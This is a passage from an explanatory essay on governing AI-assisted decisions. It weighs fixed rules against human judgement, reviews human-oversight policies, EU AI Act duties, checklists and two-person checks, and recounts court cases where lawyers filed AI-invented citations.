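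An agency that allows exceptions should therefore require the officer to name the fact that justifies each one and explain why the formula could not have accounted for it. The letter from the shelter would meet this requirement, but an officer's impression that the claimant seems honest would not.

### Deciding before the pressure starts

People sometimes write rules because they expect their own judgement to get worse. The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster studied *precommitment*, in which someone deliberately limits their own later choices. Elster named his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* after the best-known example. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He also told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be released.

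In the cost model, precommitment matters because $a$ changes with the circumstances. The officer might let through 10 per cent of dangerous files on a quiet Tuesday, but 40 per cent at the end of the month, when she has a backlog and her manager is waiting. With the other figures unchanged, the rule is worth having on the Tuesday only if $H$ is more than about 59 times $B$, but at the end of the month 13 times is enough. If the agency writes the rule on the Tuesday, it will already be in place at the end of the month, when it is most needed.

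Schelling was especially interested in how a commitment affects other people. A negotiator who visibly can't make a concession may get a better deal than one who can, because the other side stops asking for one. Similarly, if the agency's software refuses files with a recent change of address, the manager gains nothing by pressing the officer to ignore the rule.

A precommitment only works if it is hard to undo. The agency could let anyone tighten the rule at once but hold all requests to relax it for thirty days, by which time the backlog that prompted the request will probably have cleared. The delay will sometimes cause harm, because an emergency can't wait thirty days.

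Committing to a rule in advance is most useful against familiar temptations, such as skipping a check to meet a deadline. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the Sirens would do to him and what he would want afterwards. An agency that buys a new AI system often doesn't know how the system will affect it or what it will want later, so it may bind itself to a rule that makes no sense within a year.

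In later work, Elster also stressed that people who write constitutions are often binding others. Managers do the same when they write rules for officers. Ulysses had good reason to accept his ropes because he had chosen them, but an officer may never have agreed to the rule, and may know more about the files than the managers who wrote it. Those managers need some other justification, such as evidence that the rule protects claimants.

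### The case for judgement

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that responsible use depends above all on the operator's character. They write mainly about military use of *opaque* systems, whose users can't see how an input leads to an output. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for handling such a system's mistakes if the mistakes it might make can't be listed in advance.

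Rules also have exceptions. A further rule might cover when to make one, but that rule will have exceptions too, so at some point a person has to recognise that a case is different. Wood and Rebera call this ability practical wisdom. Following Aristotle, they think people acquire it through practice and good habits rather than by learning instructions. On this view, a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for, often without consulting a rule.

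Wood and Rebera use the example of the "naked soldier", a case from the ethics of war. A targeting system correctly identifies an enemy soldier whom the law permits a commander to attack, but the soldier is bathing or sitting in the sun. People disagree about whether it would be wrong to kill him then. Wood and Rebera leave that question open but argue that a human being would at least notice it, whereas the system may register only a lawful target. Its designers couldn't train it on every fact that might bear on whether to kill someone.

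People can apply the same sensitivity to the AI system itself. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can't know what the animal is thinking but learns from small cues what it is likely to do. An operator with enough experience of a system might similarly sense when it is near its limits, even if she can't explain how she knows.

Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. A commander can make only so many good decisions before tiredness and stress affect the next one. They imagine one who faces an enemy that is mobilising but hasn't attacked. She can manage the current threats herself, but not if the enemy opens a second front. They say she should not use opaque systems by default, but should consider them when she expects to run out of judgement otherwise and when simpler systems and other people can't take over enough of the work. She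 might then let a system sort surveillance data, or let one choose and engage targets on its own if the targets are limited to incoming missiles and drones.

No general rule could tell an officer when to do this, because the answer depends on how much judgement she has left. She needs honesty to assess herself and courage to admit her limits. If she lacks these qualities, a superior who knows her should withhold the system from her or give her explicit orders.

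Wood and Rebera would keep rules, and they describe character as one layer of protection among several, each of which covers some of the gaps in the others. A commander can also use rules to check her intuition, which may be wrong if it differs widely from them. But Wood and Rebera insist that someone must still interpret the rules, and that no rule can guarantee that they do it well.

### How good does the judgement have to be?

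In the cost model, the rule is much harder to justify when operators are very good. If officers let through 5 per cent of dangerous files instead of 20, and nothing else changes, $H$ has to be about 158 times $B$ before the rule is better. For a group of officers this good, Wood and Rebera may well be right about all but the gravest harms.

However, their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of how often trained operators make mistakes. The experiments on AI advice suggest that wrong advice can mislead even trained doctors. Armies select their officers, train them for years and put them under superiors who know them. Most organisations that use AI do none of this. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website may leave the decisions to whoever set it up.

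A more basic difficulty with asking people to monitor their own judgement is that exhaustion impairs the judgement they need to notice it. Wood and Rebera sensibly remark that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision", but the commander who most needs the nap may be the least likely to think so. A limit on working hours applies whether or not she notices that she is tired. Sometimes an alert person will have to go home, but an organisation can usually tolerate that mistake.

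Wood and Rebera's answer to the worry about fading skills makes this problem worse. To stop people delegating too much, they suggest that anyone who has delegated a task should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left. On a scale from 100 to 0, a commander might aim to finish at 5. If she overestimates her capacity by 10 points, she will run out before the day ends and have nothing left for a surprise. Wood and Rebera also concede that they have no sure way to prevent the loss of a particular skill that people always delegate first.

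Wood and Rebera plausibly claim that human judgement can't be written down as rules. This counts more against rulebooks than against AI, because it doesn't show that machines can't share that judgement. They argue that if these abilities were codifiable, engineers could put them into the system. But modern AI systems learn largely from examples, so they can respond to features that no engineer listed. A language model given a description of the soldier bathing might well remark that he is bathing, though experiments would be needed to show whether it would do so reliably.

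Their own proposals also include defaults that are close to rules, such as "don't use an opaque system unless you would otherwise run out of judgement" and the simpler "don't use a system you don't understand". Both are short enough for an army to print on a card. They leave some room for interpretation, but they limit what even a confident commander may do. An organisation could adopt these defaults for everyone and give wider discretion to people whose past decisions have held up well under review.

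### Rules with recorded exceptions

An agency can often get much of the benefit of discretion by letting staff depart from a rule if they write down why. Suppose the benefits agency keeps its ban on files with a recent change of address, but lets a second officer approve an exception. In the 2,000 files from before, with invented figures again, this might have the following effect:

| | Discretion | Rule with exceptions | Strict rule |
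|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses let through, out of 100 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless uses blocked, out of 1,900 | 95 | 190 | 570 |

Discretion is best if allowing a harmful use is less than about 6 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, leaving aside the time that approvals take. The rule with exceptions is best between 6 and 190 times, and the strict rule is best above that. The middle range is wide because the exceptions allow 380 more harmless uses and only two more harmful ones. This advantage disappears if the second officer approves everything. For a use that could help someone start an epidemic, the strict rule is better even with a careful second officer.

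The records of exceptions are useful in themselves. If officers keep making exceptions for students, the agency can exempt students from the rule and eliminate that paperwork. If one officer requests ten times as many exceptions as her colleagues, someone can ask her why.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, apply a similar idea to an employer's decision to replace a human role with AI. They work at the Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish banking group, though they say their settings are not official group policy. Their protocol puts each role through a series of tests, called gates, and stops at the first one the role fails. The first gate concerns savings, and each of the others uses a risk score from 0 to 1.

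| Gate | What it tests | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net benefit of automation | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| 2 | Loss of knowledge that nobody has written down | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 3 | Loss of the ability to cope when systems fail | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 4 | Conflict with present or future regulation | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
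| 5 | Loss of trust among customers and staff | Below 0.70 | A person decides with help from AI |
| Final check | Weighted average of the four risks | Below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

The final check catches roles that narrowly pass every gate but carry a fairly high risk on all of them. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues try the protocol on four simplified examples. Automation would halve the cost in each, so judging by cost alone would mean automating all four. Under the protocol, only invoice entry should be automated. People should stay in charge of sorting urgent computer failures, because the bank would have no manual fallback if the AI failed too. Managers' coaches should keep their jobs but get help from AI. Senior engineers should continue to review major designs, because much of what they know exists only in their heads.

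The bank commits itself in advance by setting these thresholds before anyone proposes to automate a particular role. Anyone who later changes a threshold or a weight must create a dated version signed by an approver. This records changes to the rule rather than exceptions in single cases. A manager can still raise a threshold to get the answer he wants, but he can't easily hide the change.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also want the bank to plan for reviews. A role with a regulatory risk of 0.62 passes today, but if the risk rises by 0.05 a year as expected, it will reach 0.77 in three years. The bank would automate the role now and set a date to reconsider. Their software doesn't do this yet.

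Experts at the lab agreed on the thresholds and weights in early 2026, and nobody has yet shown that they predict which automations go wrong. A study of the bank's past decisions is under way but has no results. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues report that the 0.70 thresholds could rise by at least 14 per cent without changing the outcome in any of the four examples. This shows that the examples were not borderline, but it doesn't establish that 0.70 is the right number.

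The outcome also depends on how people fill in the form. Two analysts who enter the same inputs always get the same answer, but some inputs are ratings from 1 to 5, such as how much expert judgement a role needs, and nobody has measured how often analysts agree on them. The design reviewers' role scored 0.80 at gate 2. Under the protocol's formula, lowering its rating for expert judgement by three points would reduce that score by about 0.11, enough to get the role through the gate. An analyst can give an optimistic rating without the signature required to change a threshold.

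One part of the formula appears to be the wrong way round. It gives a higher resilience risk to a role that does not currently detect new kinds of threat. In the paper's example of a loan-approval role, changing the answer about threat detection from no to yes lowers the risk from 0.61 to 0.44, which makes the role easier to automate. Yet the bank would surely lose more by removing a person who notices new threats than by removing one who doesn't. If this is a mistake, it would affect every role the bank assessed. A manager who made the same mistake would affect fewer roles, but the error would not be written in a formula where others could find it.

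The protocol also has a weak exception. It issues a warning when 80 per cent or more of the working time in a process is automated, because staff may no longer be able to run the process by hand. It drops the warning if regulation requires a human check at any point. In the paper's example, a loan goes through five steps of equal length. The warning appears if AI does all five, but not if the law requires a person to supervise one of them. The formula does not account for whether that person has the time or skill to catch a mistake.

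## Does it help to require a human check?

The most common rule for high-stakes AI is that a person must check the system's output before anyone acts on it. This rule relies on the same judgement it is meant to correct. If the benefits officer refuses claim 31 because of its high score, requiring her to review every score only makes her judge the same file again in the same four and a half minutes. A check can still prevent harm if the person doing it has enough time, forms her own view of the evidence and loses nothing by disagreeing, but most oversight rules do little to secure these conditions.

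### Forty-one policies on human oversight

*Human oversight* means that a person monitors an AI system, approves its output or can override it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. They include laws, bills, official guidance and papers about risk scores in American criminal courts and child welfare. Green sorted them by their central requirement:

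| Central requirement | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No important decisions by machine alone | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A token human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
| A person keeps the discretion to overrule | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal agencies | People tend to overrule in the wrong cases |
| Human review must be "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients don't reliably help |

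Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. Police in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people who would be released under the score. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some judges may have weighed facts that the score leaves out, which is what discretion is for, but that can't easily explain the racial gap.

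Policies that call for meaningful review suggest that the reviewer should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Judges can already overrule risk scores. In experiments, explanations have led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and making a model transparent has left them less able to notice its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. However, Green cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors.

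Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the review is a formality. Judging reviews this way could do damage when the system is accurate. Suppose the benefits agency uses a system that makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and tells its officers to overturn 5 per cent of decisions to show that they are paying attention. They must overturn 50, so at least 30 of those reversals will be wrong. If the officers find only 4 of the real errors, 46 reversals will be wrong and 16 of the original errors will remain, so claimants will suffer 62 errors instead of 20.

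The second flaw is that a human check makes officials too comfortable with systems they should reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it does change sentences, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

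A human check also provides someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, although he admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would require institutions to explain in writing why a system suits a decision before they adopt it. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the system was. For other uses, the institution would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the system has done in rigorous tests. A decision that needs a lot of discretion would stay with people unless research showed that the system helped them.

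If the agency wants people and the system to work together, it would have to test them together. Green suggests starting with members of the public in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then repeating the test with the staff who will use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. His model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

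The benefits agency could run such a test with 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. It would plant 20 errors in the scores and give officers the files at the normal rate of 40 a morning. If they caught only 4 of the 20, the agency could no longer present the officers' review as protection for claimants. It would have to allow more time, improve the system or give up the plan.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly proposes that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use of a system. The proposal is for American states such as Maryland and Texas, which are building human review into their rules for government AI. It would improve on a single test before adoption, when staff are new to the system and probably at their most alert.

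Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the algorithm, but an agency that can't meet it usually carries on with human decisions that nobody has tested either. Paul Meehl's research on expert predictions suggests that those decisions may often be worse than the algorithm's. A fairer test would compare decisions made on the same files by officers working without the system, by other officers using it, and by the system alone.

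The proposal also relies on the judgement of agency leaders and councillors, who may want the system because it saves money. But they have months to decide and can read the test results, so they are in a much better position to judge than an officer with forty files to clear by noon.

### What EU law requires of operators

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for organisations that use high-risk systems and for the companies that build them. A system that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for essential benefits is high-risk, so the Act would cover the officer's agency if it were in the EU.

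According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

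Awareness is a fairly weak safeguard, since flawed advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even after their training. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer should catch.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the Act's nearest term for operators. Deployers must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could create a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

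"Necessary support" is a standard rather than a rule, so an officer could argue that it includes enough time to read the file. An agency that gives her four and a half minutes for a fifteen-minute task would then be breaking the law. The Act would protect claimants much better if regulators accepted that argument.

Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies and delays parts of the Act. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" (as quoted by 9am.works), but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency may therefore have met its duty by offering a good course, even if it finds that half its officers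 still mistake the score for a probability.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed the oversight duties. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older systems, from the amended law as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Duty | When it applies |
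|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk systems for listed uses, such as deciding on benefits (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027; the original date was 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | From 2 August 2028; the original date was 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
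| Other high-risk systems that were already in use | Only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin |

So no operator has to comply with Article 26 yet. The last row may matter more than the delay. A bank that starts using a system to score loan applicants in 2027 could run it for years without having to meet the Act's oversight duties, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Other laws, including the GDPR, would still apply.

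### The same checklist with different results

Surgery offers better evidence than AI on the effects of adding a compulsory check, because researchers have counted patient deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, someone asks aloud whether this is the right patient and the right operation, and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

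Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals in eight countries, some rich and some poor. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

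Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist and made them report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one adopted a checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

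The checklist may still have helped in Ontario, since the data are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death as well as with no fall. But they rule out anything close to the halving in the eight hospitals.

Neither study had a control group, so other improvements during the same months may have produced some of the first result. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, which left fewer deaths to prevent. How the checklist was introduced may matter too. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part in a research project, with local teams who introduced the checklist and collected data on its use. Ontario's hospitals had to report to the government and claimed to use the checklist in nearly every operation, but we can't tell from a completed form whether the surgeon stopped to listen.

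An AI checklist could fail in the same way. If the benefits agency adds a box marked "I have reviewed the AI's recommendation", the officer can tick it without opening the file. A question such as "Which letters from third parties are in the file, and what do they say?" is harder to answer without reading page six. It also covers a step that busy people skip, much as surgical teams sometimes forget antibiotics.

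Checklists for ethical problems are also limited because nobody can list every problem in advance. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer engineers and ethics reviewers a checklist of questions about AI projects. They acknowledge the criticism that people may think completing the form satisfies an ethical requirement. To address this, they deliberately leave the list incomplete and have groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes of a three-hour session arguing about which problems are most serious. An agency can realistically do this when deciding whether to buy a system, but an officer can't do it for every claim.

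### Two people for nuclear weapons

Some organisations require a second person instead of a better form. Under the American two-person rule, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a land-based missile's launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

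The rule mainly protects against a single person who is malicious, unstable or under someone else's control. It gives each officer a veto, whose drawbacks are worth accepting when the alternative is an unauthorised nuclear launch. The rule gives less protection against bad decisions at the top, because the officers check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise, and an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

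A second person is less reliable at catching honest mistakes, because the two may make the same one. If the first reviewer misses an error with probability $P(M_1)$, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)$$

Here $P(M_2\mid M_1)$ is the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first missed. Suppose each reviewer alone would miss 20 per cent of errors. If they work independently, 4 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer assumes that the first was careful, and so misses 70 per cent of what the first missed, 14 per cent get past both. If the second reviewer always signs, 20 per cent get past both, the same as if the agency had paid for only one reviewer.

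In August 2007, crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked whether the missiles carried warheads, but none did so properly, and nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow the aid's wrong instructions and to miss events it failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but did not reduce how often they missed unreported events.

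The EU's AI Act restricts remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. An operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The second reviewer's judgement is more independent if she sees only the two photographs being compared, and not the system's confidence or the first reviewer's answer.

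However, the EU or a member state can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to someone being detained or deported. The exception is easier to defend when police have minutes to find a kidnapped child than when they are preparing an arrest for the following week, but the wording doesn't limit it to emergencies.

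The benefits agency should probably save its second reviewer for decisions that affect many people. Requiring two managers to approve any change to the cut-off score would take a few hours a year, while a second full reading of forty claims would take each office ten hours a day.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to make the reviewer commit to her own answer first. Researchers call this kind of interruption *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think before they can accept a recommendation.

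*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants had to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in pictured meals. One version of the software asked for a decision before it showed the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these versions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people rated the most effective versions worst. The versions also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

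Making a decision before seeing an AI's advice can leave people too reluctant to accept it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If an agency used this method with a very accurate system, it could prevent a few errors of automation bias but lead people to reject a larger number of good recommendations.

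Newer studies also suggest that deciding first isn't enough. The physicians in the dermatology study all answered alone before they saw CORA's advice, yet they still gave up some correct answers when CORA was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen the advice first, but the study had no group that did. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether its opinion came first or second, which suggests that the order may matter less than advocates of deciding first hope.

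How well a human check works may also depend on what the system shows. Spatola reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their own reasoning, and that they later missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. He also cites an analysis by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task alone.

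A note that claim 31 scored highly because of "address history" doesn't help the officer, since she would have to read the whole file to evaluate it. Links to every page that mentions the claimant's address would let her find the shelter's letter in a minute.

The main drawback of deciding first is the time it takes. The officer needs fifteen minutes to form a view of a claim, so all forty would take ten hours, and the agency bought the system to avoid that. The agency could use the method on only some of the files. Suppose the system would refuse six of the forty claims. If the officer were given only those six, without their scores, she would soon realise that every file on her desk was suspicious. To prevent this, the agency could mix in six files chosen at random from the other thirty-four. The twelve files would take three hours, which fits her morning.

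Under this arrangement, the agency would refuse a claim only after the officer had read it with a fairly open mind. It would approve the other 28 without reading them, so it would pay some people who don't qualify. The random files would at least show how many. The plan is untested, and it suits an agency that is more worried about wrongful refusals than about overpayments.

### A protocol for accountants

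*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a protocol for accountants who use language models. In one of its examples, an auditor has to decide whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business.

Before the protocol starts, the auditor divides the work into small tasks. A model is a candidate to lead on calculations with fixed inputs and criteria, such as a specified financial ratio, and a person verifies the result. It can also help to find evidence such as the terms of a loan, but a person checks that nothing is missing. A person leads when the task means judging whether evidence is credible, such as a manager's email about new financing. For each important judgement, the auditor then follows four steps:

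1. She records her own conclusion, her evidence and her confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The software hides the model's answer until she has finished.
2. She reads the model's conclusion and its reasons. Each claim links to a place in the company's documents, and the model lists missing information and anything that would change its recommendation.
3. She rates her agreement with the model from 1 to 7. She also writes down any evidence that only one of them used, and where their reasoning differs.
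4. She signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the model's. The software stores it with everything from the earlier steps.

The auditor can't finish until she has recorded, for each disputed claim, that she resolved it, accepted it for a stated reason or withheld her conclusion. One version of the protocol also lets her challenge the model and read its reply before she signs.

Nobody has tested whether accountants make better decisions this way. Huang and colleagues checked parts of the software with invented records, and it correctly accepted or rejected all of them in the main tests. They also had two people classify 20 invented tasks. The two agreed on the stage of work for all 20 and on whether the task needed judgement for 18. These checks show that a computer can enforce the order of the steps and that people can apply the categories fairly consistently.

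Another of their tests shows why the second step needs a careful reader. They searched the annual reports of three banks for 18 figures, including £36 million that Barclays had set aside against losses on one class of British mortgages. The top result for that figure was a page with the right year, unit and amount. But on that page £36 million was the total of a different table, whose entry for those mortgages was £7 million. An auditor who followed such a link and saw the number she expected could easily confirm a false claim.

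Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol may not work. An auditor who starts with a wrong estimate may stick to it, or may fill in the third step as a formality, as some Ontario surgeons perhaps did with their checklist. They outline an experiment that would compare working alone, receiving advice, answering the verification questions and challenging the model. All participants would record an estimate first, so the experiment could test the later steps but not whether deciding first helps. Accounting firms would need an additional group that records no initial estimate to test that before making the whole protocol compulsory.

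### A check for the person being judged

All these remedies try to improve the reviewer. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on oversight pays too much attention to the professional and too little to the person whose life the decision affects. Ji says that person needs the chance to understand the judgement, question it and help reshape it. The argument is philosophical and extends to how AI influences people's ambitions, but it can also be applied in the benefits office.

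The claimant in claim 31 knows why she moved three times and has every reason to read her file carefully, so she could act as a reviewer at very little cost to the agency. The agency could tell her that it intends to refuse the claim because of her changes of address, and give her two weeks to reply. She could then point to the letter on page six.

Green notes that many laws let people ask for human review only after a machine has decided, when the harm may already have begun. Someone who has lost her benefits may be unable to pay the rent while she appeals. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but a notice that AI was involved doesn't show the claimant which fact she needs to correct.

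Claimants can't replace the officer's check. The man who invented three children won't report that the system failed to flag him. People who read English poorly or have no adviser may not reply, and the officer who wanted a promotion chose to refuse those people. The agency would need to offer translation and advice, and have someone outside the officer's team reread a sample of uncontested refusals.

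## Do professional codes change how people use AI?

Professional codes have clearly changed what happens to people caught misusing AI, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how people work. Law provides the best test because lawyers owed courts honesty and care long before AI existed, can lose their licences for breaching these duties, and often have their breaches described in public judgments. Yet American courts recorded far more false AI-generated material after the profession issued its warnings than before. There is no comparable record for medicine's guidance, and in the one good experiment on computing's main code, reading the code made no difference.

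### Old duties and a new tool

In 2023, two New York lawyers represented a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. Lawyers call such inventions *hallucinations*, a word they also use for false quotations and for real cases that don't support the point.

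When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two men stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He found bad faith largely because of what they did after the problem emerged.

The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became famous. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recalls hoping the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes, a hope he later called naive.

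The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states adapt for their own lawyers, responded in July 2024 with Formal Opinion 512, which concluded that its existing rules already cover AI. Managers must set clear policies on AI use, and lawyers must check its output. The amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. This leaves lawyers to judge how much checking is enough, and a lawyer in a hurry can persuade herself that a good tool needs only a quick look.

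Guidance from 2026 is more specific. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), the Alabama State Bar created no new duties in its Formal Opinion 2026-01 but warned that a lawyer who uses a tool without learning what it can get wrong fails in the duty of competence. California's State Bar replaced its 2023 guidance with a version that also covers AI agents. According to a summary on the legal website Mondaq, no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. This is close to a rule because it applies however good the tool is.

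The New York State Bar Association followed on 31 October with *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 96-page document has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, on court submissions and on systems authorised to act for a lawyer. The association is a voluntary body, so a lawyer who ignores its advice risks punishment only if she also breaks the state's binding rules.

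### What a lawyer must do before filing

The details vary by state and court. Taken together, the 2026 guidance and recent rulings ask an American lawyer to do roughly the following:

1. Learn how the tool works, what it tends to get wrong, and what happens to anything she types into it.
2. Keep confidential information out of the tool unless the client has agreed after hearing the risks.
3. Read every decision she cites. She must make sure that it exists, that it contains the words she quotes and that it supports her point.
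4. Check anything that assistants, colleagues or AI agents prepared, because she is responsible for whatever she signs.
5. Look up the court's own rules. Some judges ban AI from filings or require lawyers to disclose it. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).
6. If she finds an error after filing, tell the court and the other side at once, and explain where it came from.

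The third step takes the most time. In one Illinois case discussed below, a brief cited 58 decisions. Even at fifteen minutes each, reading them would take fourteen and a half hours.

### When the tool is made for lawyers

John Farris was appealing a prison sentence in Kentucky with a court-appointed lawyer. The lawyer had never used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw, but he had a staff member upload documents to it, and it produced first drafts of both his briefs. According to an analysis on Mondaq, he spent several hours adding to the drafts but did not adequately check them.

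In *United States of America v. John C. Farris* (2026), three federal appeal judges in the Sixth Circuit put Farris's arguments aside to deal with his lawyer, and Farris had to wait longer for his appeal. They removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him for his work on the appeal (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). They also referred him to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk and to the chief judges of the courts where he might practise. The lawyer had admitted using AI, and this appeared to be his first offence. The judges accepted that AI has promise, but they called it "no substitute for tried-and-true safeguards managed by practicing attorneys".

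His lawyer may have trusted CoCounsel because it came from a respected legal publisher. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested three other research tools from Westlaw's owner and its rival LexisNexis, which had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools gave false answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. They have probably improved since, but in 2024 the advertising was a poor reason for a lawyer to check their answers less.

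Ignorance doesn't explain every case of misuse. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the partner had used ChatGPT to write part of a brief that cited an invented case. The firm's policy required "meticulous" review of AI output, and its lawyers, including the partner, had published articles about the danger of using AI without checking it. Another court had already punished her for the same thing.

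She told the court she had expected other partners to review the brief. The lead lawyer said he did not see reading the cases as part of his final review. The firm had a policy and several reviewers, but each reviewer relied on someone else to read the cases.

### Who files false citations?

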